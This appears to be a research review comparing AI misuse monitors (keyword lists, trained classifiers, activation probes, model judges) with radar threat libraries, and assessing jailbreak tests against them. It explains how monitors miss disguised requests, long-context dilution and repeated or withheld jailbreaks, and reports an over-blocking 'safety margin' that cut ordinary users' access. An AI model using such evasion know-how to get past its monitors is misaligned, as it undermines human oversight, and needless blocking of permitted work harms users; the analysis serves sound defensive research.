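In newer data, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 59 cases in which the first evidence of exploitation preceded the first evidence of a fix, by a median of 7.6 days. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a similar estimate by Jibunoh and colleagues, who found that a flaw remains unpatched for a median of 9 days and an average of 34 after someone detects an attack. If new attacks still run for months before anyone notices them, most of the delay comes before defenders know enough to write a signature.

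Defenders can also try to find the flaws first. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. Mosk compared these firms with Chinese technology firms that had no access. The chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it was disclosed fell by about 70 per cent at the firms with the model. But those firms also disclosed more than twice as many flaws, and the number that attackers exploited did not change. Mosk's results suggest that the firms found many flaws before attackers did, but not that their customers faced fewer new attacks.

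### Modelling normal traffic instead

Anomaly detection reverses the approach of a threat library by building a model of normal traffic and flagging anything that departs from it, so nobody needs to have seen the attack before. Suppose an office printer normally exchanges small messages with a few nearby computers. If it starts sending large amounts of data abroad at night, an anomaly detector could flag it. The detector could also flag the printer if a harmless software update made it back up scanned documents overseas. Deciding how unusual something must be to count as an anomaly is a separate mathematical problem.

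By 2010, researchers had published many papers on anomaly detectors that used machine learning, often with impressive results, but few organisations relied on such detectors. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding meaningful exceptions. A program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs is trained on many examples of both, whereas an anomaly detector is typically trained only on normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspicious.

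That would work in a closed world, where the training data covers everything normal, but on real networks a great deal of harmless activity looks unlike anything in the training data. Staff install new programs, equipment breaks in strange ways, and traffic volume can change enormously from one minute to the next.

Sommer and Paxson also thought that mistakes did unusual harm in this field. A bookshop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be a disaster. Even a correct alert may be hard to use, a problem they called the semantic gap. A detector can report that a connection is unusual, but the analyst needs to know whether it is an attack and what to do about it.

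Sommer and Paxson attributed the good research results partly to unrealistic tests. Organisations rarely share recordings of their traffic, because the recordings contain private information. Many researchers therefore used the same few public data sets, which by 2010 were about ten years old and came from simulated networks. A detector could do well on them and still fail on a real network. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to aim at a narrow, well-defined threat and to find out exactly what their detectors were responding to. They did not conclude that machine learning was useless for security.

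The semantic gap seems to matter more than the number of false alarms when choosing between the two methods, because signature-based systems also produce many false alarms. The security centre that Teuwen and Zambon studied had roughly 700,000 alerts for every confirmed incident, including alerts from rules its staff had muted. A small minority of the rules caused most of the unnecessary work. Because each rule specifies what it matches, staff can work out why it is noisy and then rewrite it, limit how often it raises an alert, or turn it off. A model that only flags something as unusual is much harder to correct.

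Signature-based systems are still among the most widely deployed, according to *Network Intrusion Detection*, which credits their transparency, stability and maturity. Supporters of machine learning have replied to Sommer and Paxson. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)*, for example, presents Suricata's failure on the 2011 botnet as evidence for detectors that learn to recognise behaviour, including the one it describes. The comparison is useful because both systems ran on the same data and hardware. But Sommer and Paxson warned about this kind of evidence, and success on one old research recording does not show how many false alarms the detector would raise on a busy modern network.

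*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) offers a better reply, which addresses the semantic gap directly. It accepts Sommer and Paxson's criticism and describes a shift towards systems that look up relevant security knowledge and reason about the traffic. Such a system might detect the printer's unusual uploads, find that a recent update introduced overseas backups, and explain to the analyst why the traffic is probably harmless. Unlike a bare anomaly score, that explanation would give the analyst something to check. The approach still depends on a store of knowledge that may contain nothing about a new attack, and the paper is mainly about the risk that attackers could plant false information in that store.

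## How far does an AI misuse monitor resemble a threat library?

The simplest AI misuse monitors work like a radar library, by comparing each request with stored items. The monitors that AI companies describe in their recent documents are instead trained on examples or apply written rules, and they can give a score or a verdict to any request, however unfamiliar. A new kind of attack is therefore not reported as unmatched. It gets a score like any other request, and if the score is low, the model receives the request as usual.

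| Kind of monitor | What plays the part of the library | What happens to an input that triggers nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Word or hash list | Stored words, or codes calculated from known files | No match, so it passes |
| Similarity search | Stored harmful prompts | No close match, so it passes |
| Classifier trained on labelled examples | The examples, which the classifier no longer consults | Low score, so it passes |
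| Classifier trained from written rules | The rules and the examples made from them | Low score, so it passes, but a cautious threshold can block doubtful requests |
| Detector that uses the model's internal activations | Labelled examples, plus whatever the monitored model has learned | Low score, so it usually passes without a second check |
| Language model as judge | A written policy, plus the judge's general knowledge | It passes, often without reaching the judge |

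### Monitors that match stored items

Suppose someone asks a model to write a program that steals the passwords saved in a web browser. A monitor with a list of forbidden words might flag the combination of "steals" and "passwords". It would miss a request to "collect saved log-ins" but flag a user who asks how a criminal steals passwords and how to prevent it.

A hash list is stricter still. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file or text. Identical inputs always produce the same code, but with a standard hash, changing one letter produces a completely different one. Hash lists are therefore good at finding copies of a known image or malicious file, which people often share unaltered, but poor at recognising requests that people type themselves.

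A similarity search can match a request to a stored prompt even when the wording differs. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor then compares the new request's list with that of each stored harmful prompt, often using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. In an invented example, the request to "collect saved log-ins" scores 0.90 against a stored prompt, the worried user's question scores 0.87, and a request for a new kind of attack scores 0.35. A threshold of 0.85 flags the first two, and one of 0.88 flags only the first. Neither flags the new attack, and a threshold low enough to flag it would also flag a great deal of harmless traffic.

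The threshold, like the width of the ranges in a radar library, sets how closely an input must match a stored item. Both monitors can report that nothing matched, and staff can read the stored items and add any that are missing.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not mention either method in their accounts of their monitors for cyber and biological misuse. They may still use such lists, because companies do not publish everything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safeguards on one of its most capable models, partly summarises an internal report that includes details attackers might find useful. OpenAI does keep a stock of known jailbreaks, but it describes using them for testing. Staff run them against each new model and its safeguards to check that the defences still work.

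All three companies describe monitors trained to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has put detectors that use internal activations into the public versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar detector at Anthropic, which works with a classifier trained from written rules to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI uses activation detectors, classifiers and a language model as judge for GPT-6 Astra.

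### Classifiers that learn from examples

To build a traditional classifier, staff collect thousands of text examples and label them safe or unsafe according to a policy. Training then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier never receives the policy itself. It has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

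The examples are the nearest thing to a library, but the classifier interpolates between them instead of looking them up when a request arrives. The browser request might resemble some examples about stealing credit card numbers and others about extracting files from a browser, so it could get a high score even if no example mentioned saved passwords.

That flexibility makes blind spots harder to list. A radar analyst can look through a library and see that no entry covers a pulse interval of 540 microseconds. A classifier's training examples don't reveal its gaps in the same way, because it may catch an attack that isn't among them and miss a variation on one that is. Engineers have to test the classifier to find its gaps, and they can only test it on attacks that somebody has thought of.

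Anthropic starts with written rules, which it calls a constitution, uses them to generate artificial training examples, and trains the classifier on those examples. Anthropic describes four categories of cybersecurity request that the classifiers are supposed to tell apart in a post on the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. "Prohibited" requests include writing malicious software. "High-risk dual use" includes work that professional testers also do, such as developing a way to exploit a flaw. "Low-risk dual use" includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and "benign" includes ordinary debugging.

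Rules like these are broader than entries in a radar library. An entry describes the signal of one known type of radar, while a ban on writing malicious software also applies to software nobody has written yet. The classifier may not recognise the new software, though, because it learned the rule from examples. Even a perfect classifier would cover only its own subject. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, for example, exclude fraud and scams that involve no malicious software, although separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. A misuse outside every classifier's subject is like a radar that transmits outside the receiver's bands.

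A change to the rules has no effect until the company retrains the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the constitution to set out harmless uses of biology in detail, asked experts to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests.

### Detectors inside the model

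A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it calculates thousands of numbers, called activations, that carry information about the text so far. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The model calculates them anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a simple probe on a medium-sized model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about eight billion for even a small separate language model.

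The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. In an invented example with only two activations, the first, *a*, tends to be high when the text is about stealing data, and the second, *b*, when it is about protecting data. Training produced the formula 3*a* − 2*b* − 1 for the total, and the probe flags any score above 0.5.

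| Request | *a* | *b* | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program that steals saved passwords | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| Explain how browsers protect passwords | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Carry out a new kind of attack | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.29 |

The new attack produces little of either activation, so the probe scores it as probably harmless. The probe has no equivalent of the CH-47 helicopter's "U", so its output does not show that the request is unfamiliar. Real activations rarely have such clear meanings, and a real probe might do better if the model represents the new attack much as it represents older ones.

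*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate probe for Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its score for each token depends on earlier messages as well as the current one. Its training data contains more than a million labelled pieces of conversations in which AI agents carry out tasks.

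The researchers used something very like a threat library to prepare that data. They chose the conversation topics by working through two public catalogues of attack techniques, MITRE ATT&CK and HackTricks. An automated attacker then tried to get models to carry out harmful tasks in many different ways. The catalogues therefore guided the probe's training, and the probe could learn features that several techniques share.

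The labelling may also have left a gap in the probe's training. A language model labelled each piece of conversation by working through a series of policy questions. When the answer to a question was unclear, the model could follow both possible answers, and if they led to different verdicts, the piece got no label. Unlabelled pieces still gave the probe context but did not directly train it to recognise harm. The probe therefore had the least guidance on cases that were hard to judge, which presumably include some new kinds of misuse.

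Other gaps are unrelated to the subject of a request. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One reason is that a probe may average its scores over all the tokens. Suppose a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores 4 per token and the harmless text around it scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5, which is above zero, so the probe flags it. In a document of 10,000 tokens, the same passage barely changes the average, which is about −0.98, so the probe doesn't flag it.

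Checking a list of attack techniques would not have revealed that problem, because no technique was missing. The researchers reduced the problem with probes that give more weight to the highest-scoring tokens, but they had not fully solved similar problems with jailbreaks and long conversations.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also act as a judge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a public version of an internal tool, takes a written policy and the text to be judged, works through how the policy applies, and gives a verdict with its reasoning. If the policy bans programs that take passwords without the owner's permission, the judge could apply that rule to the browser request without labelled examples of browser theft.

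Staff can read and edit the policy, as they could a threat library, and changes take effect without retraining. But the judge model has to infer whether an unfamiliar request falls under a rule, so its knowledge matters as much as the policy's text. OpenAI recommends judge models for new or quickly changing harms, but found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate.

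Judges are also slow and need a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16 per cent of the total computing power. Companies therefore first run monitors that need less, and these decide which conversations the judge receives.

### What happens to a request that triggers nothing

With GPT-6 Astra, fast classifiers first check whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Only the conversations they flag go to a judge, which classifies the answer using a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In higher-risk uses, a probe can also pause an answer while another check assesses whether it is harmful.

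Anthropic's first check, a probe, looks for signs of harm rather than a particular topic. When Cunningham and colleagues tried their system on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 550 of every 10,000 exchanges to a second classifier, and the system flagged five for refusal. The 9,450 or so that never reached the second classifier were cleared on the probe's score alone.

A topic check has an advantage with novel threats, because a conversation about a new way to make a biological weapon is still about biology. The check can send the conversation to the judge without recognising the method. It would be less useful if the user disguised the topic of the request.

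Kramár and colleagues tested an arrangement with two thresholds. Requests with very low scores pass, requests with very high scores count as harmful, and a language model judges those in between. A middling score means that the evidence of harm is mixed, so it is not equivalent to a "U". In the table above, the new attack scored 0.29. If the lower threshold were 0.3, the attack would pass without reaching the language model.

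Anthropic has partly reversed the usual default. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. A less capable model answers any cybersecurity request that does not look clearly safe. Anthropic went further with biology, blocking almost all questions about it when Fable 5 launched. That gave some protection against biological threats that nobody had described, because being about biology was enough to trigger the block.

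A radar receiver could do the same by warning the crew about every signal in a certain band, but it would then warn them about harmless signals too. The margin had a similar drawback for patients and students, who lost access to the better model for ordinary questions. After the rules were rewritten, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. The margin also cannot catch a request that does not appear to concern a protected subject.

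Anthropic could miss an unfamiliar request when it arrives but find it later, because it can keep a record of requests it lets through. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic sorts cyber requests into those it allows, monitors or blocks. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5's users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, and the company reviews past activity for patterns of misuse.

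### Words, waveforms and repeated attempts

One objection to the comparison is that language can vary far more than radar signals. A radar must emit enough energy to get an echo back, and its hardware limits the signals it can produce. A person can ask for the same harmful thing in countless ways, including in another language or in pieces spread over several conversations.

Disguising a request can, however, make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues took two disguises that had got past Anthropic's older classifiers and tested how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions disguised in the same ways. Its accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one method and 32 per cent with the other. An attacker who needs expert help may therefore get a poor answer to a well-hidden request. But the difference between the two methods suggests that a cleverer disguise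 might reduce accuracy less.

Radar is also becoming less constrained. Vedula and colleagues explain that software-defined radars, whose signals are set in software, can switch rapidly between new waveforms while operating. In 2018 an industry engineer told the trade magazine Avionics that threats could already change their waveforms in software, with no new hardware. Other radars use or imitate the digital signals of commercial communications, so a receiver has trouble telling them apart from civilian traffic. A harmful cyber request that looks like ordinary security work poses a similar problem for an AI misuse monitor.

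Software-defined radars weaken the objection but do not remove it, since they still have to send out energy and get an echo back. They also show a limit of threat libraries that classifiers do not share. According to Vedula and colleagues, a mission data file can describe only the characteristics that its format and the software that uses it were designed to handle. If a radar can be distinguished only by a new feature of its signal, adding an entry will not help until engineers change the software. A classifier has no fixed list of features, so it can learn a new one from suitable examples.

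The bigger difference is that anyone can practise against a public AI model. An enemy radar crew does not usually find out whether an aircraft's receiver recognised their signal, but Anthropic notifies users when it blocks a request to Fable 5, so an attacker can change the wording and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better.

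Alfano and colleagues tested how much persistence helps an attacker. They gave their automated attacker 100 harmful cyber tasks to get past Beam's defences. It succeeded on 50 when it could send up to 30 queries per task, and on 84 when it could send up to 256. The defences did not change during the test, and nobody closed the attacker's account.

OpenAI treats repeated attempts as a sign of malicious intent, and it can monitor an account more strictly, limit what the account can do or ban it. Both the company and the attacker therefore learn from repeated attempts, although an attacker can spread them over many accounts.

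### The model can still refuse

A request that passes every monitor still has to get an answer from a model with its own safety training. A radar library has no such backup, although a fighter's infrared cameras serve a similar purpose when they detect an aircraft whose radar signal matches nothing in the library.

A model's refusals add most to a monitor when the two fail on different requests. Suppose the monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful requests and the model, without a monitor, would answer 10 per cent. If the failures are independent, 1 per cent of harmful requests get through both, but if both fail on the same requests, 10 per cent get through, which is no better than the monitor alone. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse biological misuse separately from its classifiers, to make shared failures less likely. A new threat may still get past both if it is missing from both sets of training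 examples.

OpenAI tested Astra's refusals with its other safeguards switched off. The model refused 91.5 per cent of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreak prompts, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that was not used to produce the training data, so Astra had not simply memorised them. But the prompts still came from automated attackers instructed to break earlier models. Kramár and colleagues consider current refusal training too weak to rely on alone, which is why they work on monitors.

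### Methods held in reserve

A wartime reserve mode is a way of operating a radar or jammer that its owner avoids using in peacetime so that no one can record it. When the owner switches to it in war, the enemy's libraries have no entry for it. Fountain and Humbert, in *Improving The Capabilities Of Cognitive Radar & EW Systems*, explain that such modes defeat libraries that rely on "predefined, repetitive parameters". Both work with Rohde & Schwarz, which promotes equipment for developing an alternative to static libraries, but the weakness follows from how a library works.

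Someone who discovers a way to misuse an AI model can do the same thing by keeping it secret until it is most useful. The company's training examples and tests will not include the method. Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreak severity takes some account of secrecy, because one of its four measures is how easily an attacker could obtain the method. A method that is already public gets the top score on this measure, and one that a trusted researcher has reported and kept confidential gets zero. But the company can rate only the methods it knows about, so the scale will not include one that an attacker is saving.

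The resemblance weakens when it comes to testing, because a jailbreak is harder to test in secret than a reserve mode. A military can try out a reserve mode on a remote range or in a laboratory. If a model runs only on a company's computers, an attacker has to test a jailbreak for it there, and the company may keep a record. The attacker could practise on a model that anyone can download, but OpenAI tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, so a jailbreak that works elsewhere might not work against Astra.

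A saved jailbreak can also go out of date. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8 per cent of the high-risk biology jailbreak prompts, while Astra refused 97.3 per cent of the same prompts. Anyone who had saved those prompts would have found most of them useless after a single new release. An air force can improve its receivers too, but a recorded signal is little help against a radar mode that has never been transmitted.

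Using a jailbreak also exposes it to the company that runs the model, often more than once. OpenAI is less worried about a single dangerous answer than about the repeated, tailored help it thinks someone would need to build a biological weapon. A reserve mode might only need to guide one missile, whereas a jailbreak for such a project would have to keep working for weeks while the company could observe its use. A cyberattack could need much less. If one answer reveals a serious flaw in widely used software, the attacker may have what they need before anyone notices the jailbreak.

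## How much unfamiliar misuse do AI monitors catch?

In February 2025 Anthropic reported that a misuse monitor called Constitutional Classifiers had cut the success rate of 10,000 automated jailbreak attempts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The same month Anthropic invited the public to attack the system, and within a week one team had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most or all of a set of forbidden questions.

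The two results are compatible because a monitor can catch most attacks of the kinds its designers thought of, and a fair number of other kinds, yet still fail against someone who keeps trying until they find an attack it misses. How much unfamiliar misuse it catches depends on how unfamiliar the misuse is and whether the attacker can try again.

### Three tests of increasing difficulty

Suppose engineers know 20 ways to disguise a harmful request. They train a monitor on 500 examples of each disguise and then test it on 100 new examples of each. This is the easiest test, because the monitor has already trained on every disguise in it.

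Researchers could make the test harder by training the monitor on 19 disguises and testing it on a twentieth, which they call "held out". The hardest test is to let people attack the monitor, find out which attempts it blocks and change their approach.

A high score on the easiest test is weak evidence of performance on the hardest, because the score is an average and an attacker needs only one method that works. If a test uses 20 disguises equally often, a monitor that catches every example of 19 and none of the twentieth scores 95 per cent. An attacker who tries them all will eventually find the twentieth and can then use it for every question. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of the examples of each disguise gets the same score, but no disguise gets past it every time. Neither score measures how well the monitor would catch a disguise that the engineers have never seen.

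Detection rates also leave out whether an attack works on the model. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) calculates overall success by multiplying the share of attempts that get a harmful answer from the model by the share that the detector misses. If an attack works on the model 60 per cent of the time and the detector catches 90 per cent of attempts, 6 per cent succeed overall (0.6 × 0.1). An attack that works on the model only 20 per cent of the time but escapes detection half the time succeeds more often, at 10 per cent. The calculation is exact only if the detector catches the same share of attempts that work on the model as of attempts that don't. If wording that works on the model also tends to evade the detector, more attacks will succeed than this calculation gives.

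### How Anthropic made the training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic turned its written rules into training examples. The rules list harmful topics, such as buying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as school chemistry. A language model without safety training wrote requests on all these topics and answered them. Another model removed any refusals from the answers, because refusals labelled as harmful answers would teach the classifier to flag refusals as harmful.

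The researchers then varied the examples by translating them, rewording them and putting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and asked it to write new attacks. To reduce false alarms, they added harmless requests written by contractors. They trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the model produced them, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

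Varied training data is meant to help classifiers catch unfamiliar attacks, and some evidence suggests that it does. Classifiers generally became more robust as the researchers added more kinds of alteration to the training data. Larger classifiers also had a smaller performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks when checking requests.

### Attacks left out of training

To test the classifiers, Sharma and colleagues built jailbreak attempts around ten questions about chemical weapons. They kept only the attempts that got a harmful answer from a model without safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14 per cent of the attempts on its own and more than 95 per cent with the classifiers.

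The researchers made 5,681 of the attempts using techniques and alterations absent from the training data, some of them entirely new. But it is unclear how far the 95 per cent figure measures performance on unfamiliar attacks. In the paper, it refers to held-out attempts, while in Anthropic's post it refers to 10,000 prompts that included many of the most effective existing attacks, so it probably covers both familiar and unfamiliar types. Sharma and colleagues also chose the thresholds that caught the most attempts in their jailbreak data, within limits on false alarms. Thresholds chosen that way usually do slightly worse on new data.

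The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and the share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant, although it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

Unexpectedly, the classifier that checked answers did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. The alterations made the requests unfamiliar, but the answers may still have resembled those in the training data. A useful answer has to contain the forbidden information however the request is altered. The unfamiliar attacks also tended to make the model's answers worse, and poor answers may have looked more suspicious.

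Teuwen and colleagues found the same when they compared network rules. The rule that checked the server's response outperformed the one that checked the request. For an AI monitor, the advantage of checking the response is smaller if an attacker can disguise the model's answer as well as the request.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) tested FrameShield, a jailbreak detector that uses a model's internal activations, on harmful goals that were absent from its calibration examples. In most cases it did nearly as well on these as on familiar goals. A detector that has learned a disguise from requests about malicious software may therefore recognise the same disguise around a request about poisons. The test does not show how well FrameShield would detect a new disguise.

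A fair test of a detector on a new kind of jailbreak needs a control, because any change in the traffic might make the detector perform worse. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a test with such a control. The researchers left out each of ten jailbreak sources in turn and assembled sequences of attacks that change source partway through. In 2,310 sequences the attacks switch from one known source to another, and in 365 they switch from a known source to the one left out. If a detector does worse only in the second group, unfamiliarity is the likely cause. All the attacks targeted Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, so the results may not apply to the monitors that large companies use now.

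Tests on jailbreaks collected from real users are more realistic, though nobody outside the company that trained a monitor can be sure which of them were in its training data. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) compares a new system of that name, built by the same researchers, with two existing monitors, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation tool. The new system detected 87.5 per cent of these jailbreaks, compared with 54 per cent for Llama Guard 4 and 49.2 per cent for OpenAI's tool. Results depended heavily on the choice of attacks, with Llama Guard 4's detection rate ranging from 49 per cent on one set to 100 per cent on another.

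The systems also differed in how often they flagged harmless requests. The table below applies their measured rates to a hypothetical million requests, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks.

| Monitor | Jailbreaks caught (out of 1,000) | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 875 | About 16,000 | 5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 540 | About 1,000 | 35% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 492 | About 22,000 | 2% |

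GuardrailAgent catches 335 more jailbreaks than Llama Guard 4 but raises about 15,000 more false alarms. A company that simply blocks flagged requests might accept that tradeoff, but one that sends every alert to a person might not. The tradeoff is hard to see in many tests because they use unrealistic proportions of harmful requests. *Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, for example, uses equal numbers of harmless prompts and jailbreaks.

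Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024) designed a benchmark, *BELLS*, to test monitors on future failures as well as known ones. They planned separate tests for established failures, for emerging failures and for newer kinds of AI system, such as agents that carry out a series of actions. The tests of emerging failures would be the most relevant to novel threats. But the original paper worked through an example only for agents, using records of ethical and harmful behaviour in a text-based game. It left the other tests, and a rigorous evaluation of existing monitors, for later work, so it offers a good design for testing monitors on unfamiliar failures but doesn't establish how many they catch.

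### People who adapt

Before the automated test, Anthropic had invited 405 people to attack a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part over two months, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours attacking the prototype (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

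Nobody won the full prize. None of the participants' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to, but a programming error had let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged its answer.

However, the prototype was too strict for ordinary use because it refused about 44 per cent of normal traffic. A monitor that blocks so much will stop many attacks it doesn't recognise. The low-refusal version that scored 95 per cent in the automated test was a different system, and the people in this exercise never attacked it.

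The public challenge in February 2025 was a better test of a practical monitor. Its 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges with a version of Claude. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions about chemical weapons in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one.

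Those failures are a tiny share of the 300,000 exchanges. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can keep using it, so the effort needed to find the first one matters more than the average result.

The challenge was easier than real misuse in two ways. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and update the system. However, a determined group could work for longer than a week.

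Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because, like OpenAI, they expect a weapons project to need help many times. They illustrate this with a simple model in which a project fails if any of its steps fails. With full help from an unguarded model, an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step. They assume that an attacker facing the prototype gets full help on 60 per cent of steps and partial help on the rest, where the chance of success is 50 per cent. The overall chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77 per cent. Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the project falls from about 8 per cent (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰).

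On this model, even a monitor that misses some misuse offers a lot of protection. The result depends heavily on assuming that steps are independent and that a failed step ends the project, but people can notice some mistakes and ask again, as the researchers acknowledge. The model also does not apply to misuse that needs only one good answer.

### What later testing found

Further testing by Anthropic showed that attackers could disguise an exchange so that the request and the answer each looked harmless on its own. In response, Cunningham and colleagues built a classifier that judges the answer together with the request, and later added the probe described in the previous section. They asked people to attack each version and counted serious weaknesses, meaning methods that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model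 would give.

| Version | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Weaknesses per million attempts | Added computing (older design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
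| Probe followed by a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and well supported. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1 per cent to computing, compared with 23.7 per cent for the 2025 system. It also reports an 87 per cent fall in the refusal rate, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. But the final version's rate is only about a third lower than that of the retuned older design in the table, and the two intermediate versions refused fewer requests than the final one.

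The improvement in robustness is less certain, because the counts are so small. If the final version were no better than the older design, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and testers are equally skilled. The researchers also changed the questions and prizes between versions, which makes the rates harder to compare. The final version may well be the strongest, but one weakness in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence that it is much stronger than the version before it.

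People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final version, less than half the time participants spent on the public challenge in 2025, and found no universal jailbreak. In the prize competition for the version with two classifiers in sequence, nobody had found a method that got detailed answers to every question either. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the competition did find universal jailbreaks for that version, after substantial effort and with automated tools. One group's failure to find a universal jailbreak may therefore reflect who the attackers were and how long they had.

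Cunningham and colleagues also replayed about 7,000 old exchanges from human attackers whose work was not in the training data. Only about 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded against the best probe. Replaying old attacks is easy and repeatable, and it tests a monitor on unfamiliar attackers. But those attackers were not responding to this probe, so the result belongs with the held-out tests rather than the adaptive ones.

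After a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic introduced a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This is the easiest kind of test, because Anthropic built the classifier after learning of the technique. The result is almost no evidence about whether the classifier would catch a technique Anthropic has not seen, though it is good evidence that the company closed a known gap.

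### Tests by outsiders

Government and independent testers have also attacked models from several companies. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. However, finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

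Several hours is still a small obstacle for a determined attacker, but AISI's experts sometimes have advantages ordinary attackers lack. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that Anthropic gave British and American government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. An ordinary user learns only whether a request was blocked. If the threshold for blocking is 0.5 and a change in wording lowers a request's score from 0.95 to 0.80, the user sees the same refusal as before, but a tester with access to the scores can see that the change helped.

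*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either that cost less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed. The cost differed more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models.

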